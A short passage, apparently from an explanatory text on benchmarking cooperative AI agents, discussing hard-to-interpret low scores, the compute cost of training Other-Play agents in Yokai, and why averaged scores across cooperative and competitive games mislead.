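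A low score in a complex game is also hard to interpret. A model that scores 6% in alem may be cooperating badly, or it may not know how to find food. Researchers need single-player tasks or simpler versions of the game to tell which.

Computing power limits how many games and methods researchers can study. Wolski and colleagues trained 176 agents to compare different programs for Other-Play in Yokai. Each agent took up to nine hours to train, so training them all could take almost 1,600 hours on one graphics processor. They say this is why they studied only one game and one method for zero-shot coordination.

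Combining games also has the same problem as the mixed track, where the average depended on which partners were in the pool. An agent that scores 90% in games with common interests and 10% in games with conflicting interests averages the same as one that scores 50% in both. The first agent might be an excellent teammate at Hanabi and a poor partner in a negotiation, so researchers should report the two scores separately.
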